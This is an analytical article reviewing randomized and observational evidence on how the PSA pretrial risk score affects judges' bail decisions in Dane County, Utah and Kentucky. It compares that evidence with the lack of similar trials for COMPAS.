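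APPR's claim predicts this pattern. But Mecklenburg was already using a different risk tool, according to a supplementary report from MDRC. The study therefore compares the PSA, new training and new policies with an older tool and older policies, so the scores may have contributed a lot or very little. MDRC calls its evidence on racial disparities there only suggestive.

### Kentucky before the PSA

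The two best-known studies of Kentucky's judges are mainly about a 2011 law that made a risk score a mandatory part of the bail decision. They are easy to misread as tests of the PSA because Kentucky was the first state to adopt it, but the state did so in 2013 and was using a different formula when the law passed.

Megan Stevenson studied the effects of pretrial risk assessment in Kentucky in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using more than a million cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but release rose only slightly, and both changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. After accounting for regional trends within the state, she found no change in the racial gap in detention.

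In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright studied judges under a law that made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Judges overrode the default more often for black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. So a recommendation can widen a racial gap even if the formula treats both groups alike, because the judge decides when to follow it. This could happen with the PSA too, since judges are just as free to depart from its recommendations.

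### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, the researchers could separate the effect of the scores from that of the county's other reforms, such as more text reminders and a shorter wait for the first hearing. Those reforms applied to everyone, but only the even-numbered cases came with a PSA printout.

The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The interim report by Greiner and colleagues, from Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab, covers 2,262 arrests from the first 12 months, each followed for a year. They estimated that this was about 20 per cent of the information the trial would produce. They hoped to publish a final report in 2022, but a paper published in September 2025 still used interim data.

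The court commissioner who heard the cases gave signature bonds to 68.9 per cent of people when he had the printout and 71.1 per cent when he didn't. A difference that small could easily be chance. But the printout seems to have made him more lenient with people who had low scores and stricter with people who had high ones. When he had it, people with a new-arrest score of 2 were more likely to get a signature bond, and people with scores of 4 or more were less likely to.

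The scores may not have caused this. Among people with a violence flag, 15 per cent fewer got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, yet he told the researchers that he paid little attention to the flag. One suggested explanation is that flagged people tend to have long records, which the printout showed more clearly than the usual file did. The trial tested the whole printout, so a clear summary of someone's record, without any scores, might have had a similar effect.

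Greiner and colleagues also report that the printout cut the variance of bail amounts roughly in half. This result looks fragile because most people had no bail to pay, while one person's bail was $1 million. A single bail of that size in a group of 1,131 cases would account for about half of the difference in variance, and two would account for all of it. The test they used is also unreliable for data this lopsided.

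The study found no significant effect on missed court dates, new arrests, days in jail or several measures of racial fairness, but the printout may still have had an effect. The data couldn't rule out a rise or fall of 3.5 percentage points in the rate of missed court dates. For time in jail before the case ended, the plausible range ran from 10.5 fewer days to 2.9 more on average, and a county would care about a change at either end.

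### Did the commissioner make fewer mistakes?

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,891 first arrests from the trial to test whether the printout improved the commissioner's judgment. The next table compares his decisions with the recommendations from the county's Decision Making Framework. Staff worked out these recommendations whether or not he saw them. The counts come from the paper's 2024 preprint.

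| Recommendation | Decision | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), from 69.9 to 75.5 per cent. With the printout, the commissioner gave signature bonds more often when they were recommended and cash bail more often when it was recommended, so the overall split barely changed. Adding up the rows shows that he gave signature bonds in 74.8 per cent of cases without the printout and 74.4 per cent with it. Even when he saw a recommendation of cash bail, he gave a signature bond almost half the time.

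More agreement is an improvement only if the recommendations are better than the decisions they replace. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone whom police then arrest for a new offence, and requiring cash from someone who would not have been arrested for a new offence if released on a signature bond.

Because of selective labels, nobody can count the second kind directly, but randomization makes it possible to estimate how much the printout changes their number. Suppose, using invented figures, that each half of the trial contains 100 people and that the same unknown number in each half would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Of the people who would stay out of trouble, the commissioner gives signature bonds to 52 without the printout and 55 with it. Whatever the unknown number is, he therefore requires cash unnecessarily from three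 fewer people when he has the printout. In a real trial the two halves match only approximately, which adds some uncertainty.

The researchers found no significant change in either kind of mistake, or in the total. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the trial could have missed a modest improvement. In a rough check using an earlier version of the data, published by Imai and colleagues, the total error rate was about 1.7 percentage points lower with the printout, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for facts about each case, which may have narrowed that margin. Overall, the results suggest that the printout did not greatly improve accuracy.

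They also found that the printout would help most in cases with a violence flag and fairly high scores for both missed court and new arrests. Showing it only in those cases would have cut the error rate by just one percentage point.

### Following every recommendation

The same data only partly show what would have happened if the county had followed every recommendation automatically. The commissioner sometimes required cash when the framework recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved without the cash requirement. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated a range of possible error rates instead of a single figure.

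For new arrests, following the recommendations would have led to clearly more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner's own decisions. The recommendations weren't clearly better at avoiding the opposite mistake, a signature bond followed by an arrest. The commissioner's decisions were clearly better overall if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as that mistake. Below that ratio, the data don't clearly show which was better.

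According to the preprint's introduction, the recommendations also have a significantly higher error rate for missed court dates and violent arrests. The detailed results support this only for violent arrests. For missed court dates, the commissioner's advantage is clear only when an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as the other mistake, so the comparison is inconclusive when the two are weighted equally. The main text of the published version omits the claim and gives results only for new arrests.

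The violence result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the framework recommended cash bail so often that it was almost bound to have a higher error rate than the commissioner, however well the scores ranked people. It recommended cash bail for 36 per cent of people, the commissioner required it from 25 per cent, and police arrested about 5 per cent for a violent offence. Suppose 5 per cent would also have been arrested if everyone had a signature bond. Even if the framework had identified all of them, it would still have recommended cash bail unnecessarily for 31 per cent. The commissioner's error rate couldn't have been much above 30 per cent, even if he had missed all of them.

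That is a fault in the county's cutoffs, which it could change without changing the PSA. These results are good evidence against following Dane's framework automatically, but much weaker evidence against the scores.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the nine PSA facts, in a slightly longer form, to Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, and asked it to choose between cash bail and a signature bond. Llama 3 also would have required cash unnecessarily from more people than the commissioner did. Much stronger models now exist, so this result is weak evidence of how a current one would do.

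### Race and sex in Dane County

Imai and colleagues found little sign that the printout changed racial differences in the commissioner's decisions, but they found hints that it made him more lenient with women and stricter with men who had high scores. The percentages in this table come from their counts.

| Received a signature bond | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white women (154 cases) | 79% | 92% |
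| White women (246 cases) | 79% | 79% |
| Non-white men (734 cases) | 71% | 70% |
| White men (757 cases) | 76% | 73% |

Among men, the gap between white and non-white defendants fell from 4.5 to 3.3 percentage points, a change that could easily be due to chance. The apparent benefit for women comes almost entirely from non-white women, the smallest group. If seven more of the 73 non-white women in the printout group had been required to pay cash, their rate would have been 82 per cent and most of the difference would have disappeared. Imai and colleagues call the evidence on sex suggestive, which seems right. The PSA doesn't use sex as a factor, so if the effect is real, it comes from women's records or from how the commissioner read them.

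### One commissioner, half the printouts

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, object to the design of the Dane trial. The analysis assumes that the commissioner's decision in one case didn't depend on whether he had seen a printout in others. But people like to be consistent, so someone who sees a score in only half of their cases may ignore it, or may apply its logic to the other half. Either would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of giving the judge a score every time.

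They describe two other ways the design could matter. A judge who sees many high scores may stop reacting to them, and a judge who notices the tool's mistakes may stop trusting it. They used the Dane data to simulate how the estimated effect would change under different designs.

The simulation shows how the problem could arise but doesn't establish that it did. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to each person's first arrest, partly to keep cases independent, and they cite earlier checks that found no sign of one case influencing another. Those checks can't show what the commissioner would have done if given a printout in every case. Raji and Liu point to a better design, already common in economics, that varies the amount of treatment across groups. For example, some judges would see the scores in a quarter of their cases and others in three-quarters.

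The Dane County study couldn't have done this because it included only one decision-maker. That is probably a bigger limitation than the one Raji and Liu raise. However many cases the final analysis includes, it will describe how one commissioner responded to the PSA, and another might have followed every recommendation or ignored them all.

### More release in Utah

The Utah trial, held in Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan counties, is much larger. *Triage Score* analyzes 9,855 first arrests from it. The researchers randomized by defendant, so if a judge received the PSA at a person's first arrest, judges would also receive it at any later one. Judges worked from paper files alone. People whose out-of-state records the software couldn't read were left out.

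Judges in the trial chose own-recognizance release in 23.6 per cent of cases with the PSA and 18.3 per cent without it. The paper's main text doesn't give these overall rates, which come from adding up the percentages in its first table. The difference of 5.3 percentage points is more than chance would plausibly produce in a trial this size.

The researchers also report the share of people in each group whom police arrested or cited for a new offence within two years. Weighted by group size, these rates average about 16 per cent without the PSA and 17 per cent with it. The difference could be chance, since the figures are compatible with anything from no increase to an increase of about two percentage points. The main text has no similar breakdown for missed court dates, so the figures test only part of APPR's claim.

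This is the best evidence so far that the PSA itself can lead judges to release more people without a large rise in new arrests. But a judge's decision doesn't always determine whether a defendant stays in jail. Some people pay bail and go home, while others stay in jail because of another case or an immigration hold, even though the judge ordered them released on their own recognizance. So the effect on the number of people in jail could be smaller or larger than 5.3 points.

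Utah's judges usually didn't follow the framework's recommendations. When they could see that it recommended own-recognizance release, they still required cash in about 72 per cent of cases. Judges without the PSA required cash in about 80 per cent of cases that would have received the same recommendation.

### Similar advice, different judges

The framework's PSA-based recommendations were very similar in Dane County, Wisconsin, and in Utah, but they differed from the court's decisions in opposite directions. When the recommendation and the decision differed, the recommendation was usually harsher than the commissioner's decision in Dane County and more lenient than the judge's in Utah. All the percentages below come from adding up figures in the researchers' tables and text.

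| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Framework recommended own-recognizance release | 64% | about 65% |
| Judge chose it, without PSA | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| Judge chose it, with PSA | 74.4% | 23.6% |
| Judge agreed with framework, without PSA | 69.9% | about 42% |
| Judge agreed with framework, with PSA | 75.5% | about 48% |

Both frameworks recommended own-recognizance release for nearly two-thirds of people. The Dane County commissioner was already granting it to three-quarters, while Utah's judges were granting it to fewer than one in five. Agreement with the recommendations rose by about 6 percentage points in both places. In Utah, nearly all the disagreement came from judges requiring cash against the recommendation, so closer agreement meant releasing more people. In Dane County, the commissioner had disagreed in both directions, and the changes cancelled out.

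This comparison is imperfect because the two groups of defendants differed. In Dane County, for example, people arrested for misdemeanours could post bail from a statewide schedule and never reach the hearing. Utah's judges also decided without hearing from a defence lawyer, which might make any judge more cautious.

Still, the pattern suggests that the PSA's effect on release depends on how strict the judges already are. A court considering the PSA can compare what its planned matrix would have recommended in last year's cases with what its judges did. The PSA may raise release rates if the judges were much stricter than the matrix, but if they were already more lenient, it probably won't and could lower them.

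Utah's trial is one of a series with similar designs at several sites, so more evidence should be possible. With results from enough sites, researchers could check whether the effect on release depends on how strict the judges were before they received the scores.

### High risk doesn't mean bail will help

A PSA score estimates how likely someone is to fail if released, not what would happen if the judge required cash instead. *Triage Score* argues that courts often treat the first estimate as if it were the second. It sorts defendants into four types by what each person would do under either decision. The last two columns add an invented example of two groups of 100 people.

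| Type | Arrested if released on own recognizance? | Arrested if judge requires cash? | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 60 | 50 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 25 | 5 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 15 | 35 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 0 | 10 |

If the judge releases everyone on their own recognizance, police arrest 40 people in each group, so a perfectly accurate risk score would be the same for both. If the judge requires cash from everyone, arrests fall to 15 in group A but rise to 45 in group B, perhaps because some people lose their jobs while they try to raise the money. The risk score doesn't distinguish the group in which cash bail reduces arrests from the group in which it increases them.

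The same objection applies to any condition in a release matrix, including closer supervision for people with high new-arrest scores.

The researchers propose a "triage score" that would estimate how likely a person is to be each type. They haven't built one, and doing so would be hard because each defendant gets only one decision, so nobody can observe which type they are. Researchers have to compare similar people who got different decisions and assume that the decisions alone explain any difference in what they did afterwards.

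That assumption is more believable in Utah than in most places because the researchers obtained the files the judges worked from, including the arresting officer's sworn account. They used a language model to convert those accounts into data they could adjust for. In Dane County, a lawyer might mention a defendant's family or job in court, and the researchers would have no record of it.

The study then compared the decisions Utah's judges made with the PSA and without it. Which decisions were better depends on how much weight a court gives to avoiding cash bail, new arrests and regret over unnecessary restrictions. The more weight it gives to avoiding cash bail, the more often decisions made with the PSA are clearly better, partly because the PSA led judges to require cash less often. A court that thinks cash bail does a lot of harm will prefer almost any change that reduces it, so the result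 doesn't show that the PSA helped judges pick the right people to release.

Both trials leave that point open. In Dane County, the researchers could measure whether the commissioner's errors fell, and they found no clear improvement. In Utah, the scores moved more people from cash bail to release, but a simple instruction to use less cash bail might have done the same.

### No similar trial of COMPAS

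COMPAS does not appear to have been tested in a comparable pretrial study. In their first report on the Dane County trial, Imai and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, it was the first real-world randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges in criminal cases. Experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades before either tool existed.

Other evidence on COMPAS doesn't show how judges respond to the scores either. Blomberg and colleagues couldn't tell how much Broward County's judge relied on them, and judges in San Diego weren't using the CAPA yet when Northpointe studied it there.

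Neither the increase in Utah nor the flat result in Dane County shows how COMPAS would affect judges' decisions. Judges might respond differently to a single score from 1 to 10 than to the PSA's two scores and a flag, and in both trials the PSA came with a specific recommendation. A court choosing between the tools has some evidence about the PSA's effect on judges, though it is mixed, and almost none about COMPAS's.
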